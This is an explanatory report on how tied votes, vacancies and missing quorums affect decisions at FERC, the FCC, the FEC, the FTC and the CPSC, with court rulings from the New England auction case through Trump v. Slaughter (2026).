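The auction was for capacity, a commitment to supply power, or use less of it, when the region needs it three years later. The price normally falls round by round, and suppliers drop out until the remaining offers just cover the region's needs. In February 2014 too few suppliers competed, so ISO New England set prices under its administrative rules. The cost of one year's capacity for the region rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion.

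One of FERC's five seats was empty at the time, which allowed the four members to tie. Power Magazine reported that Tony Clark and Norman Bay saw evidence that a supplier had abused its market power and wanted a hearing, while Philip Moeller and LaFleur would have approved the result. The tie did not follow party lines, since Clark and Moeller were Republicans and Bay and LaFleur were Democrats. When the deadline passed, FERC's secretary issued a notice that the new prices were in force.

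Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Connecticut officials asked for a rehearing. The secretary replied that there was no order to rehear, and they took the case to the D.C. Circuit, which dismissed it in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016). Judge Brown wrote for the court that FERC can act only by majority vote, so a tie is not an act of the commission, and the secretary's notices merely described the tie's effect. The challengers pointed out that the court does review some tied votes at the Federal Election Commission. Brown answered that the election statute expressly allows lawsuits over that commission's failure to act, and that the Federal Power Act did not.

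The challengers also argued that FERC had unlawfully withheld a decision it had a duty to make. A court can order an agency to act only if the law requires a specific action. The Federal Power Act declares unreasonable rates unlawful, but it says only that FERC "may" suspend a rate and has authority to hold a hearing. Brown concluded that FERC had no duty to do either.

The court was uncomfortable with the result. LaFleur had argued that FERC could not examine the prices if ISO New England had followed its approved auction rules. Brown called that view "questionable at best" but said the court had no power to rule on it and that any remedy had to come from Congress. The challengers could still file a complaint under section 206, but they objected that they would then have to prove their case themselves and, because of an earlier settlement, meet a stricter legal test.

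### The 2018 amendment

In his testimony, Danly described an oddity in the law after this ruling. An opponent who persuaded only one of four commissioners lost by three votes to one and could go to court, but an opponent who persuaded two produced a tie and could not.

Under a Senate bill, any inaction that let a rate take effect would count as an order accepting it. Danly doubted that the bill was needed, since such cases were rare and section 206 was available. He also thought that it was too broad, because it covered every kind of inaction, and that it might be futile. If the commissioners tied again on the rehearing request, a court would still have no order or reasoning to review and would probably have to send the case back.

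The Senate committee's revised bill dealt with the last two objections. The text in the Congressional Record (2018) covers only 2–2 votes caused by a vacancy, incapacity or recusal. It requires each commissioner to explain their view in writing and allows an appeal if the commission ties again on rehearing. The version that became law in October 2018 also covers rates that take effect because FERC has no quorum.

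The amendment applies to electricity rates under the Federal Power Act but not to gas rates under the Natural Gas Act, which can also take effect by default. It also does not mention a tie that arises because a fifth commissioner chooses to abstain.

Under the amendment, the rate also still takes effect by default, with no added refund condition. When FERC lacks a quorum, a staff suspension is therefore still more useful to customers than an appeal after FERC fails to act.

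### The PJM dispute

The main test came from PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity market in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM's capacity auction sets a minimum price for certain offers. Without it, a company that buys more capacity than it sells could offer capacity from its own plants below cost, push down the auction price and save more on its purchases than it loses on its sales.

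In 2019 FERC ordered PJM to apply its minimum offer price to power plants eligible for state subsidies, including many renewable and nuclear plants. PJM came to think this made customers pay for capacity they did not need, because the auction could pass over plants that would be running anyway. In 2021 it proposed a much narrower rule.

FERC again had four members. Democrats Richard Glick and Allison Clements supported the proposal, and Republicans Mark Christie and Danly, who was by then a commissioner, opposed it. Christie agreed that the existing rule was "unsustainable" but thought the replacement confusing and too weak. The new rule took effect by default, and the commissioners tied again on the rehearing requests. Under the old law, the dispute would have ended there, but this time Ohio's and Pennsylvania's utility regulators and two groups of power producers could appeal to the Third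 Circuit.

The court had to decide whose reasons to review. The Ohio regulator later argued that a tied commission has no reasons, so judges should decide for themselves whether the new rule was reasonable. The Third Circuit instead applied the ordinary standard, under which a court upholds a FERC order unless it is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence. The court considered all four commissioners' statements, as the law firm Bracewell (2023) noted, but treated Glick and Clements's joint statement as the reasoning behind the deemed order. In December 2023 it found their reasoning sound and upheld the rule.

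Christiansen, Solomon and colleagues defended this approach in *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition*, when Ohio asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that if a tie had no reasons behind it, a court would have to find every such order arbitrary. Any opponent could then cancel a rate just by suing, even though Congress had decided that rates should take effect unless a majority of the commission rejects them.

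The argument fits the statute, but it makes a tie nearly as good as a majority for the company that files the rate. A court defers to two commissioners out of four as much as it would to three. An opponent who persuades two commissioners can now go to court, as can one who persuades only one, but the second vote helps little there.

The amendment therefore addresses the criticism that a tied vote prevented judicial review. It would probably have helped in the New England case by letting a court rule on LaFleur's "questionable" view of FERC's powers. It does not address the broader complaint that customers can face a large increase that no majority has found reasonable.

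According to Christiansen and colleagues, only two other appeals had involved similar circumstances by May 2024. One began when FERC lacked a quorum. After regaining its quorum, FERC asked the court to return the case and issued orders by majority vote, which the court then reviewed. In the other, *Advanced Energy United v. FERC*, the D.C. Circuit (2023) resolved the dispute by reviewing other orders that a majority had approved.

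## The Federal Communications Commission: tied votes and decisions by bureaus

A tied vote at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) usually blocks change, whereas a tie at FERC lets a new electricity rate take effect. The FCC's existing rules stay in force, and a company buying another's broadcast licences has to wait for the commission's consent. But the FCC's bureaus, staff divisions that each handle one area of its work, can give that consent on the commission's behalf. Chairs of both parties have left major decisions to the bureaus, sometimes when the members were evenly split and sometimes when the chair had a majority.

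### Two Democrats and two Republicans

Ajit Pai, the Republican chair, left the FCC on 20 January 2021, when President Biden took office. Two Democrats and two Republicans remained, and the fifth seat stayed empty for two years and eight months.

Biden took nine months to nominate Gigi Sohn, who had co-founded the advocacy group Public Knowledge and advised an earlier Democratic chair. Republican senators objected to her criticism of Fox News and to her seat on the board of a non-profit whose streaming service, Locast, had lost a copyright case against the television networks. Sohn blamed the opposition on lobbying by cable and media companies. The Senate Commerce Committee tied 14–14 on her nomination in March 2022, and the full Senate never voted on it. She withdrew in March 2023, on the day Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator, announced that he would oppose her. Anna Gomez, a telecommunications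 lawyer, took the seat that September.

The most prominent policy delayed by the vacancy was the restoration of net-neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. A Republican majority had repealed the FCC's rules in 2017. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the commission under Biden, wanted to restore them but had only two votes. On 19 October 2023, 24 days after Gomez took the oath, the commission proposed new rules by three votes to two. It adopted them by the same margin in April 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down the following January. The rules might have had a better chance in court without the delay. The D.C. Circuit had upheld similar rules in 2016 under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned two months after the 2024 vote. Even under *Chevron*, however, judges might have rejected the new rules on other grounds.

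An overdue review of media ownership limits also waited for a third Democratic vote, which came in December 2023. The four members could still act when they agreed. In 2022 they unanimously barred new equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE and gave satellite operators five years to remove dead satellites from low orbit. The commission recorded few ties because the chair decides what comes to a vote and had little reason to schedule votes she would not win, so a count of tied votes would understate how much the empty seat delayed.

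In February 2023, with the commission still split, the FCC's Media Bureau sent Standard General's $8.6 billion purchase of Tegna, an owner of local television stations, to a hearing before an administrative law judge. The buyer's financing would have expired before the hearing could finish, and the deal collapsed in May without the commissioners ever voting on it. Brendan Carr, then one of the commission's two Republicans and now its chair, later told senators in *Nexstar—Tegna Transaction Letter* (2026) that the bureau's order had effectively killed the deal.

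### How a bureau decides for the commission

The bureau could do this because Congress allows the FCC to delegate almost all its work. Under section 155 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, a staff decision has "the same force and effect" as one by the commission. The FCC's rules limit how each bureau may use this power. The Media Bureau must refer a case to the commissioners if it raises new questions that precedents cannot settle.

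Anyone harmed by a bureau's decision can ask the commissioners to overturn it by filing an application for review. Challengers must do this before they can go to court, and the appeal period begins only after the commission has ruled on every application in the case. The commission must rule on each application and cannot legally delegate that task to staff.

But the statute sets no deadline for the ruling, and the bureau's decision normally stays in force in the meantime, so merging companies can complete their deal. The challenger can sue only after the commission denies the application, so a commission that agrees with its staff can delay a lawsuit by not ruling.

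### Seventeen days without a quorum

In June 2025 the commissioners temporarily lost the power to rule on any application. Geoffrey Starks, a Democrat, had announced in March that he would leave, and Nathan Simington, a Republican, gave two days' notice. Both left on 6 June. Carr and Gomez were the only members until Olivia Trusty, a Republican, took the oath 17 days later.

The two departures left the commission unable to adopt new rules. But Blair Levin, an analyst and former FCC official, told Bloomberg Law in *FCC Departures Gut Panel With Big Merger, Investigation Pending* (2025) that the departures were unlikely to derail Carr's agenda completely. Broadcast Law Blog expected staff to keep processing routine licence transfers and technical changes. In *Is the Federal Communications Commission Out of Commission?*, Public Knowledge also expected staff to keep certifying equipment, renewing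 licences and handling satellite applications.

Carr could also use an FCC rule that allows the chair to convene the available members as a "Board of Commissioners". The board can propose rules but cannot adopt final ones, decide the merits of a case or rule on an application for review. Trusty arrived three days before the June meeting, so the meeting did not depend on the board's authority.

The validity of staff decisions made during those 17 days was less certain. On one view, staff are the commission's agents, and their authority ends when the commission can no longer act. Public Knowledge compared this to a power of attorney, which lapses when the person who granted it dies. On the other view, a delegation is more like a will. It takes effect under the law that authorised it, even if whoever made it no longer exists.

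Public Knowledge leaned towards the second view but called it "a very weak lean". The labour board's statute requires a three-member quorum "at all times", a phrase the FCC's statute lacks. The FCC's statute also gives staff decisions the same legal force as the commission's.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Laurel Baye* suggests that delegated power ends when the labour board loses its quorum, but its ruling in *UC Health* suggests that staff can keep that power. Both rulings interpreted the labour statute, so neither settles the question for the FCC.

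The FCC's review procedure makes a lost quorum more serious for challengers. If a bureau approves a merger while the commission lacks a quorum, nobody can rule on a challenger's application for review, and the challenger cannot appeal to a court without that ruling. Bednar and Phillips want courts to relax such requirements when an agency's inaction prevents judicial review. In a later case, the FCC's lawyers argued in *Reply of Federal Communications Commission in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that judges cannot make exceptions to a requirement that Congress wrote into a statute. If the lawyers are right, only Congress can relax the FCC's requirement in this way.

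Public Knowledge predicted that the commission would wait for a quorum before deciding on Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, because opponents were likely to challenge such a major decision by a bureau. The commission did wait, and approved the deal in July 2025 by two votes to one, with Gomez dissenting.

### Large mergers without a vote

Other large deals never came to a commission vote. In May 2025, staff approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of Frontier, a broadband provider. The commission then had two members from each party, so a vote could have tied and left the companies without approval. Staff also approved the cable company Charter's $34.5 billion purchase of its rival Cox in February 2026, when Republicans had a two-to-one majority and the chair no longer needed to avoid a tie.

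The Republicans had the same majority when Nexstar, another owner of local television stations, tried to buy Tegna for $6.2 billion. FCC rules prevented one owner from reaching more than 39 per cent of the country's television households or owning more than two stations in a local market. According to *Federal Communications Commission's Opposition to Emergency Motions for Stay* (2026), Nexstar would reach 54.5 per cent after the purchase, even with a discount that counts only half the households in markets served by UHF stations, which broadcast on higher frequencies.

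Nexstar applied to the FCC on 19 November 2025 and asked for waivers of the national limit and of the local limit in 23 markets. The Media Bureau accepted the application on 1 December and took comments until late January. In February a group of House members, including the Democrats Bell and Carter (2026), wrote that a waiver of this significance required a transparent vote by the full commission.

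On 19 March 2026 the bureau approved the purchase, waiving the national limit and the local limit in 21 markets. It found that a larger Nexstar could invest more in local news and better compete with streaming services and bargain with the national networks. Nexstar had promised that day to sell stations in six markets, expand its local news and temporarily extend the rates it charged cable and satellite companies to carry its stations. The companies completed the deal almost immediately. In *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026), Gomez described the same-day approval and closing as an effort to avoid judicial review.

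### Was the waiver a new question?

Opponents, including cable companies and the advocacy group Free Press, filed an application for review the next day. Free Press (2026) argued that the bureau had exceeded its authority by deciding novel questions.

Gomez agreed, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026) that the commission had never determined whether it could or should waive the 39 per cent limit, so the commissioners had to decide that first. She also objected that the bureau had approved one of the most consequential broadcast deals in recent memory "behind closed doors".

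Carr replied that the commission had already settled the legal question. It found in 2016, under a Democratic chair, that it had authority to change the national limit, and left that finding in place in 2017 under a Republican chair. The bureau has long had power to waive FCC rules, so in his view it had merely applied existing precedent.

The 2016 decision supports Carr only in part. It found that the commission could revisit the limit in a rulemaking, in which the members invite public comment and vote on a rule for every company. Waiving the limit for a single company is a further step, even if the power to change a rule normally includes the power to waive it. The decision also did not determine that a company reaching 54.5 per cent of households would serve the public. The commission still had an open rulemaking on whether to keep the limit, which makes it harder to describe the policy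 question as settled.

Gomez had a broader objection, which would apply even if the commissioners had voted. In 2003 the FCC tried to raise the limit from 35 to 45 per cent. Congress responded in 2004 by directing the agency to "modify its rules" and set the limit at 39 per cent. Carr takes this as an instruction to write an ordinary rule, which the FCC can later change. He cites a 2002 D.C. Circuit ruling that treated the earlier 35 per cent figure as a starting point.

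That ruling predates the 2004 law, which changed the limit, removed it from the FCC's periodic review of ownership rules, and prohibited the agency from declining to enforce it. The law also gave companies that exceed the limit through acquisitions two years to comply. Gomez concludes from these provisions that only Congress can change the limit.

### What a vote would have changed

Carr also defended decisions by staff as normal practice under both parties. Under the Democratic chair Tom Wheeler, staff approved deals worth $10.5 billion and $17.7 billion. Under Pai, they approved three broadcast mergers worth between $3.1 billion and $4.6 billion. Carr added that the FCC had blocked a large deal without a vote in 2023 but had not done so under his leadership.

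These examples are an answer to the complaint that a deal of this size always needs a vote, but a weaker one to the complaint about novelty. Carr does not identify an earlier case in which a bureau waived the national limit, and all three broadcast mergers were smaller than Nexstar's. The earlier waiver of the local limit that he cites, for a third station in Indianapolis, came only about three weeks before the bureau approved the Tegna deal.

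Staff can also decide faster than commissioners, who would otherwise have to vote on thousands of routine applications. The Media Bureau decided Nexstar's case 108 days after accepting it, within the FCC's informal target of 180. But a vote would not necessarily have taken much longer, because FCC members can vote in writing between meetings, and Carr and Trusty could have approved the deal over Gomez's dissent.

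A vote would therefore probably have produced the same result. Its main practical effect would have been to let the opponents appeal at once. Carr correctly told the senators that the bureau's decision was not final because opponents had asked the full commission to review it, but this also meant that the opponents could not go to court until the commission answered.

### Waiting for the commission

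The opponents went to the D.C. Circuit anyway, within four days of the approval, and asked the judges to suspend the bureau's decision and review it, or at least to order the commission to rule on their application. In *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the court declined on 28 April to suspend the decision. It also told the FCC to say when it would meet its "nondiscretionary obligation" to rule.

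The FCC replied in *Opposition of Federal Communications Commission to Emergency Petitions for Writ of Mandamus* (2026) that it expected to be able to act that year and was considering the application alongside the rulemaking on the national limit. The public-interest groups objected in a brief published by Free Press that the commission had publicly celebrated the deal without answering their request to suspend it.

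On 9 July the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeals as premature and refused to order the commission to act. A court will order an agency to act only if its delay is egregious. The judges held that three months was not, because Congress had set no deadline and an injunction in another case already protected the opponents.

That injunction came from a federal court in California, where the satellite television company DIRECTV and a group of states had sued Nexstar under antitrust law. In April the judge ordered Nexstar to run Tegna's stations separately until the court decided the case. The antitrust lawsuit thus protected the FCC's opponents, and it did not depend on whether the bureau had authority to approve the deal. Without the injunction, Nexstar could have combined the two companies' operations for months before any court reviewed the FCC's approval, and the judges might have viewed the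 delay differently. They left the opponents free to return if circumstances changed.

DIRECTV argued instead that an application for review should suspend a bureau's decision, because Section 155 gives the decision the commission's force "unless reviewed". The FCC answered that a decision loses its force only once the commissioners have reviewed it, and that the D.C. Circuit had rejected DIRECTV's reading in 1986. DIRECTV's approach would stop companies from completing a merger before the commissioners considered it. It would also let any opponent delay a routine deal by filing an application, and the commission would still have no deadline for answering.

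### The commissioners repeal the limit

On 6 August 2026 the commission voted two to one to repeal the national limit, according to Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*. The Federal Register (2026) published the repeal on 12 November. By 1 December a coalition led by Free Press had asked an appeals court to block it, as Butts reported in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule* (2026). The coalition could go straight to court because the commissioners themselves had voted.

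The repeal may make it easier for the commission to uphold the bureau's March waiver, since the waived rule would no longer exist. The repeal does not end the antitrust case. *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard arguments over the California injunction on 17 November.

The FCC entered the autumn of 2026 with three members, Carr, Trusty and Gomez, and two empty seats. Its quorum is three, so the August vote could not go ahead without Gomez, who opposed the repeal. Her term ended in June, but the FCC's holdover clause allows her to stay until Congress ends its 2027 session. If any of the three leaves before a new member arrives, the commission will again be unable to vote, but the bureaus can continue approving mergers if their delegated authority survives.

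## The Federal Election Commission: an even party split

At the FCC, an even split between the parties ends when somebody fills the fifth seat. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules on money in federal elections, has an even split by design, because neither party may hold more than three of its six seats. The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025) lists the decisions that need four votes, including opening an investigation, approving an enforcement action, making or repealing a rule, going to court, and issuing an advisory opinion, which tells a campaign whether something it plans to do is legal. Neither party can therefore make these decisions without a vote from outside the party.

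The FEC, the Election Assistance Commission and the International Trade Commission are among the few federal commissions with an even number of seats. Congress can decide in advance what a tie means. For the trade commission, it provided that a tied vote on whether imports have injured an American industry counts as a finding of injury. At the FEC, a tie means the proposed action fails.

### Why Congress accepted ties

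Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal exposed illegal fundraising by President Nixon's re-election campaign. Members of Congress worried that a later president could use the agency against opponents. Senator Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, warned against creating "a tool for harassment by future imperial presidents".

The original law divided the appointments equally among the president, the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore. The Supreme Court struck that down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) because the Constitution does not let Congress appoint such officials. Since then the president has nominated all six members, although party leaders in Congress reportedly still suggest names. The party cap and the four-vote rule became the main protection against presidential control.

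When the FEC's six members consider a complaint and split three to three, the case normally ends. They close the file, and the complainant can sue. When fewer than four members are in office, the case stays open, but the five-year limit for seeking penalties keeps running. The FEC needs four votes to act, so the voting rule also works as a fixed-number quorum, and with exactly four members the FEC can act only unanimously.

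### How often the members tie

Published estimates of the deadlock rate range from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent, mainly because they count different things. In most complaint cases, the general counsel circulates a recommendation. If nobody objects, the commissioners approve it by a written "tally vote". Otherwise they discuss the case in a closed meeting, so most cases that reach a meeting are already disputed. Separate programmes for fines and dispute resolution handle many simpler violations, such as late reports.

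The table shows how much the rate falls when a count includes these routine cases. The figures up to 2018 come from a former FEC chairman's testimony in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission* (Smith, 2019). The later figures come from *Supplemental Responses*, which three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gave to a House committee.

| Period | Cases counted as deadlocked | Narrow count | With routine cases |
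|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 – June 2009 | Deadlocked enforcement cases | 13% | 6% |
| 2018 | At least one split vote | 59% | 26% with tally votes, 15% with fines and dispute resolution too |
| April 2019 – April 2023 | At least one split vote | 64% | 46.7% with tally votes |
| April 2019 – April 2023 | Only split votes, apart from closing the file | 14% | 10.3% with tally votes |

Counting every case with at least one split vote overstates the problem. As Cooksey and colleagues point out, members often propose motions they expect to lose, to put their preferred outcome on record, and then agree on something else. Counting only the cases in which every vote split understates the problem, because it leaves out cases in which the members tied on the main allegation but agreed on a minor one. The 14 per cent figure is probably the closest to the share of discussed cases decided by a tie, though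 somewhat too low.

Ties have become more common. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants to restructure the FEC, the Democratic commissioner Ann Ravel found that members deadlocked on at least one alleged violation in 4.2 per cent of cases in 2006 and 37.5 per cent in 2016. Civil penalties fell from $5.6 million to $595,000 between those years, although ties may not explain the whole fall. An internal review found that only 2.6 per cent of votes from 1993 to 1999 split, but it counted votes rather than cases, so its figure is not comparable with Ravel's.

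Smith told Congress in 2019 that the increase was probably temporary. But with tally votes included, the share of cases with a split vote was higher in the next four years than in 2018. Vacancies explain part of the problem. From February 2018 to August 2019 the FEC had only four members, so one dissent could block a motion. Among discussed cases, the share with a split vote fell from 85 per cent in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2022, after new members filled the empty seats.

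### The defence of the tie

Smith defends the even split whether commissioners vote as partisans or as experts. If they vote for their party's interests, he argues, a seventh member would let one party punish the other's campaigns. If they vote as experts, an even split shows that the law is unclear, and an agency should hesitate to punish someone under an unclear law. He compares the FEC with the FCC under Tom Wheeler, where 26 per cent of major orders passed 3–2 on party lines. If one party's appointees found violations by party-line votes in a quarter of campaign cases, he argues, the public would stop accepting the results.

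He adds that critics of the FEC cite the same protection to defend decisions they like. When Republicans complained of biased investigations, a group that wanted to abolish the FEC replied that none could have started without a Republican vote.

Events in 2025 support part of this defence. President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic chair, but the Republicans still could not act alone because they could never hold more than three seats. At the FCC or the FTC, a president's party can hold a working majority. However, the protection has a gap because the cap covers only party membership, not loyalty. Steven Walther, who called himself an independent, took his seat on the recommendation of the Senate's Democratic leader. A president could look for a sympathetic independent to cast the fourth vote.

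The main difficulty with the defence is that a tie always favours the accused. If one party generally wants less enforcement, ties will give it much of what it wants even when its own campaigns are not involved. Smith answers that critics would be no happier to lose by three votes to two. But other campaigns would learn from a majority decision what the law allows. Garrett notes that some election lawyers treat a tie as an opportunity to test the limits of the law, while others think it leaves the matter unresolved.

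Smith concedes that ties do more harm when campaigns need guidance. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010 removed limits on corporate election spending, and the FEC took nearly five years to repeal the rules it had made obsolete. Smith blames the delay on members who wanted new disclosure rules in exchange. The four-vote rule let them block the repeal, just as it lets members block enforcement.

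### What courts do with a tied vote

The election statute lets a complainant sue when the FEC dismisses a complaint, and a court can set the dismissal aside if it is "contrary to law". If the FEC then fails to correct its error within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. A tied vote makes the court's review awkward because the commission as a whole has given no reasons for the dismissal.

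The D.C. Circuit addressed dismissals that result from a three-to-three split in two cases, in 1987 and 1992. It treats the members who voted to dismiss as the "controlling group" and reviews their written statement as the agency's reasoning. A court can therefore review an interpretation from three members who could not have adopted a rule, even though the other three rejected it. The Third Circuit took a similar approach in the PJM dispute at FERC.

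Two later D.C. Circuit rulings, in 2018 and 2021, made many of these dismissals unreviewable. Both cases involved Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group. The court held that it could not review a dismissal if the controlling members had relied on prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom not to pursue a case even if someone may have broken the law. Courts generally leave such choices to agencies, which have to decide how to use limited staff and money.

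Critics object that half of a commission is not the agency. In its request for a rehearing, CREW (2021) quoted Judge Patricia Millett's dissent, which warned of "dangerously easy evasion of judicial review". It also quoted Weintraub, who thought her colleagues could now avoid scrutiny by adding the "magic words" to any statement. End Citizens United PAC (2024), a Democratic-aligned group, argued that Congress provided for lawsuits because it expected an evenly divided commission to deadlock.

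That group filed two complaints in 2018 about the Florida politician Rick Scott and a political committee that supported him. The FEC dismissed one citing prosecutorial discretion and the other for lack of evidence. A panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld both dismissals in January 2024, but that October the full court vacated the ruling and agreed to rehear the case. At the argument in February 2025, several judges were sceptical of the 2018 and 2021 precedents, according to a news report republished by End Citizens United. Others doubted whether the group had suffered the kind of harm required to sue.

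The dispute affects how well the even split works. If courts can review the reasons for a tie, three members can block a case only by giving a lawful explanation, but if citing discretion prevents review, they can block it by agreeing to cite discretion.

### Deceptive AI in campaign advertising

Federal law prohibits candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and prohibits anyone from impersonating a campaign to raise money. In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FEC to address deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) by amending its rules to make clear that this prohibition covers deliberately deceptive AI-generated advertisements.

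The commissioners deadlocked in June on whether even to ask for public comment. Public Citizen filed a new petition on 13 July, and on 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment, as described in Inside Political Law's *FEC seeks comment on AI petition after earlier deadlock* (2023), but the vote did not commit them to any further action.

On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the commissioners voted five to one against starting to write a rule on AI, according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. They instead adopted an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without adding to it. They reasoned that the statute "is technology neutral" and already applies to fraud committed with AI.

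Public Citizen got confirmation that the old prohibition covers AI, but no new regulation or disclosure requirement. Two of the Democratic members, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, acknowledged the limits of this approach in the FEC's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124* (2024). They noted that more than a dozen states had passed laws on AI in campaign advertising that year, and doubted that regulators could stop foreign adversaries and others who ignore the law.

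A tie delayed the petition by about two months, but members of both parties made the final decision. The need for four votes may have favoured a narrow compromise, but only one member opposed the decision, so a five-seat commission would probably have reached the same result. The missing quorum had a larger effect, because during the 2026 midterm campaign the FEC could neither enforce its interpretation nor advise a campaign on how it applied to a particular advertisement.

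### Three earlier losses of the quorum

The FEC first lost its quorum in January 2008, when temporary appointments expired and left one Republican, David Mason, and one Democrat, Weintraub. The members had prepared for this in December 2007, the same month as the labour board, but gave themselves much less authority to act without a quorum. An amendment to the FEC's internal procedures, Directive 10, let the remaining members approve educational guides, appoint certain staff and settle basic administrative matters.

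Mason and Weintraub also discussed requests for advisory opinions in public. They could not vote on the requests, but they wanted campaigns to have some idea of their views in an election year. Some election lawyers objected that two members had no authority to offer guidance. The commission regained its quorum after six months, and the new members inherited a backlog of enforcement cases, lawsuits and unfinished rules.

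The FEC lost its quorum for the second time when Matthew Petersen, a Republican, resigned at the end of August 2019. The Senate confirmed Trey Trainor 262 days later, according to The Fulcrum's *Campaign watchdog agency can reopen*. He took office on 5 June 2020, but four weeks later another Republican, Caroline Hunter, resigned, and the FEC again lacked a quorum until December. It had a quorum for only about six weeks of 2020, a presidential election year.

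### The 2026 midterms without a quorum

The fourth loss of quorum has lasted longer than the others. One Republican resigned in January 2025, Trump removed Weintraub shortly afterwards, and a second Republican left on 30 April, which reduced the commission to three members. Trainor resigned in October, leaving only Broussard and Lindenbaum, both Democrats.

That last departure also affected the limited powers in Directive 10. If only members of one party vote for a motion, the directive treats it as "not approved". The clause prevents one party from controlling a depleted commission, but with only two Democrats in office, it appears to stop them from using even their administrative powers.

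According to Broussard's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), staff continued to do much of the preparatory work. They reviewed and published campaign finance reports, answered questions, ran training sessions, accepted complaints and recommended how the commission should handle them, but nobody could act on those recommendations. The FEC could not resolve enforcement cases or audits, issue rules or advisory opinions, or take part in most lawsuits. The Justice Department could still prosecute campaign finance crimes, but the FEC is responsible for civil enforcement.

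By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). A restored commission may run out of time to seek penalties in some of them. It will also have fewer experienced staff. The agency estimates that it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year.

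Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but the Senate Rules Committee did not hold a hearing until after the November midterms. It approved them on party lines on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December on a list of more than 100 nominees that included both, a few weeks before Democrats take control of the chamber.

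If they are confirmed, the FEC would have two Republicans and two Democrats. All four would have to agree before it could open an investigation or answer a campaign's question, and a single resignation would leave it without a quorum again. Broussard's term expired in April 2023 and Lindenbaum's ends in April 2027, but the FEC's holdover clause has no time limit, so both can stay until successors take office.

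## The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission: one-party and one-member commissions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has the same cap of three members per party as the FEC but only five seats, so one party can hold a majority. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, and the Republicans continued to run the commission without them. Two months later he dismissed the three Democrats at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which sets safety standards for household goods and can order recalls. The CPSC has a stricter quorum rule than the FTC, but for almost a year its only remaining member used powers that Congress had given to a commission of five.

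### The dismissals and the 1935 precedent

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Its members serve staggered seven-year terms, and the president chooses the chair. The statute allows the president to dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts how the Federal Trade Commission lost its Democratic members. When Trump took office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, the chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs usually do, leaving two members from each party. Trump then dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct.

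Republicans would have gained a majority without the dismissals. Trump had already nominated a third Republican, Mark Meador, and the Senate confirmed him in April by 50 votes to 46, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Mark Meador Confirmed as Newest Republican FTC Commissioner*. If Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed, they could have voted against the majority and published dissents, but they could not have blocked it.

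Slaughter sued, relying on a precedent about the same clause. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC member, in a one-line letter that gave none of the reasons the statute requires. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It held that the FTC exercised no part of the president's executive power, because its work was "quasi-legislative" when it investigated and reported for Congress and "quasi-judicial" when it advised courts on antitrust remedies. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to dismiss FTC members, and it later created dozens of similar commissions.

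The lower courts followed this precedent and ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. In most states in the 1780s, governors could act only with a council's consent, and the framers rejected that model. Roberts reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone and can answer for subordinates only if he is free to dismiss them. In his account, the first Congress accepted this principle in 1789 when it created the first government departments, and the Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926).

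Roberts then considered the modern FTC, which enforces about 80 statutes. It issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and the Court had described each of these powers as executive in earlier cases. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it built the independent agencies. Roberts replied that this was "precisely the problem", because officials shielded from the president often become more dependent on Congress. He also rejected her proposal that courts accept any reasonable limit on removal. Under that test, he wrote, Congress could take control of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

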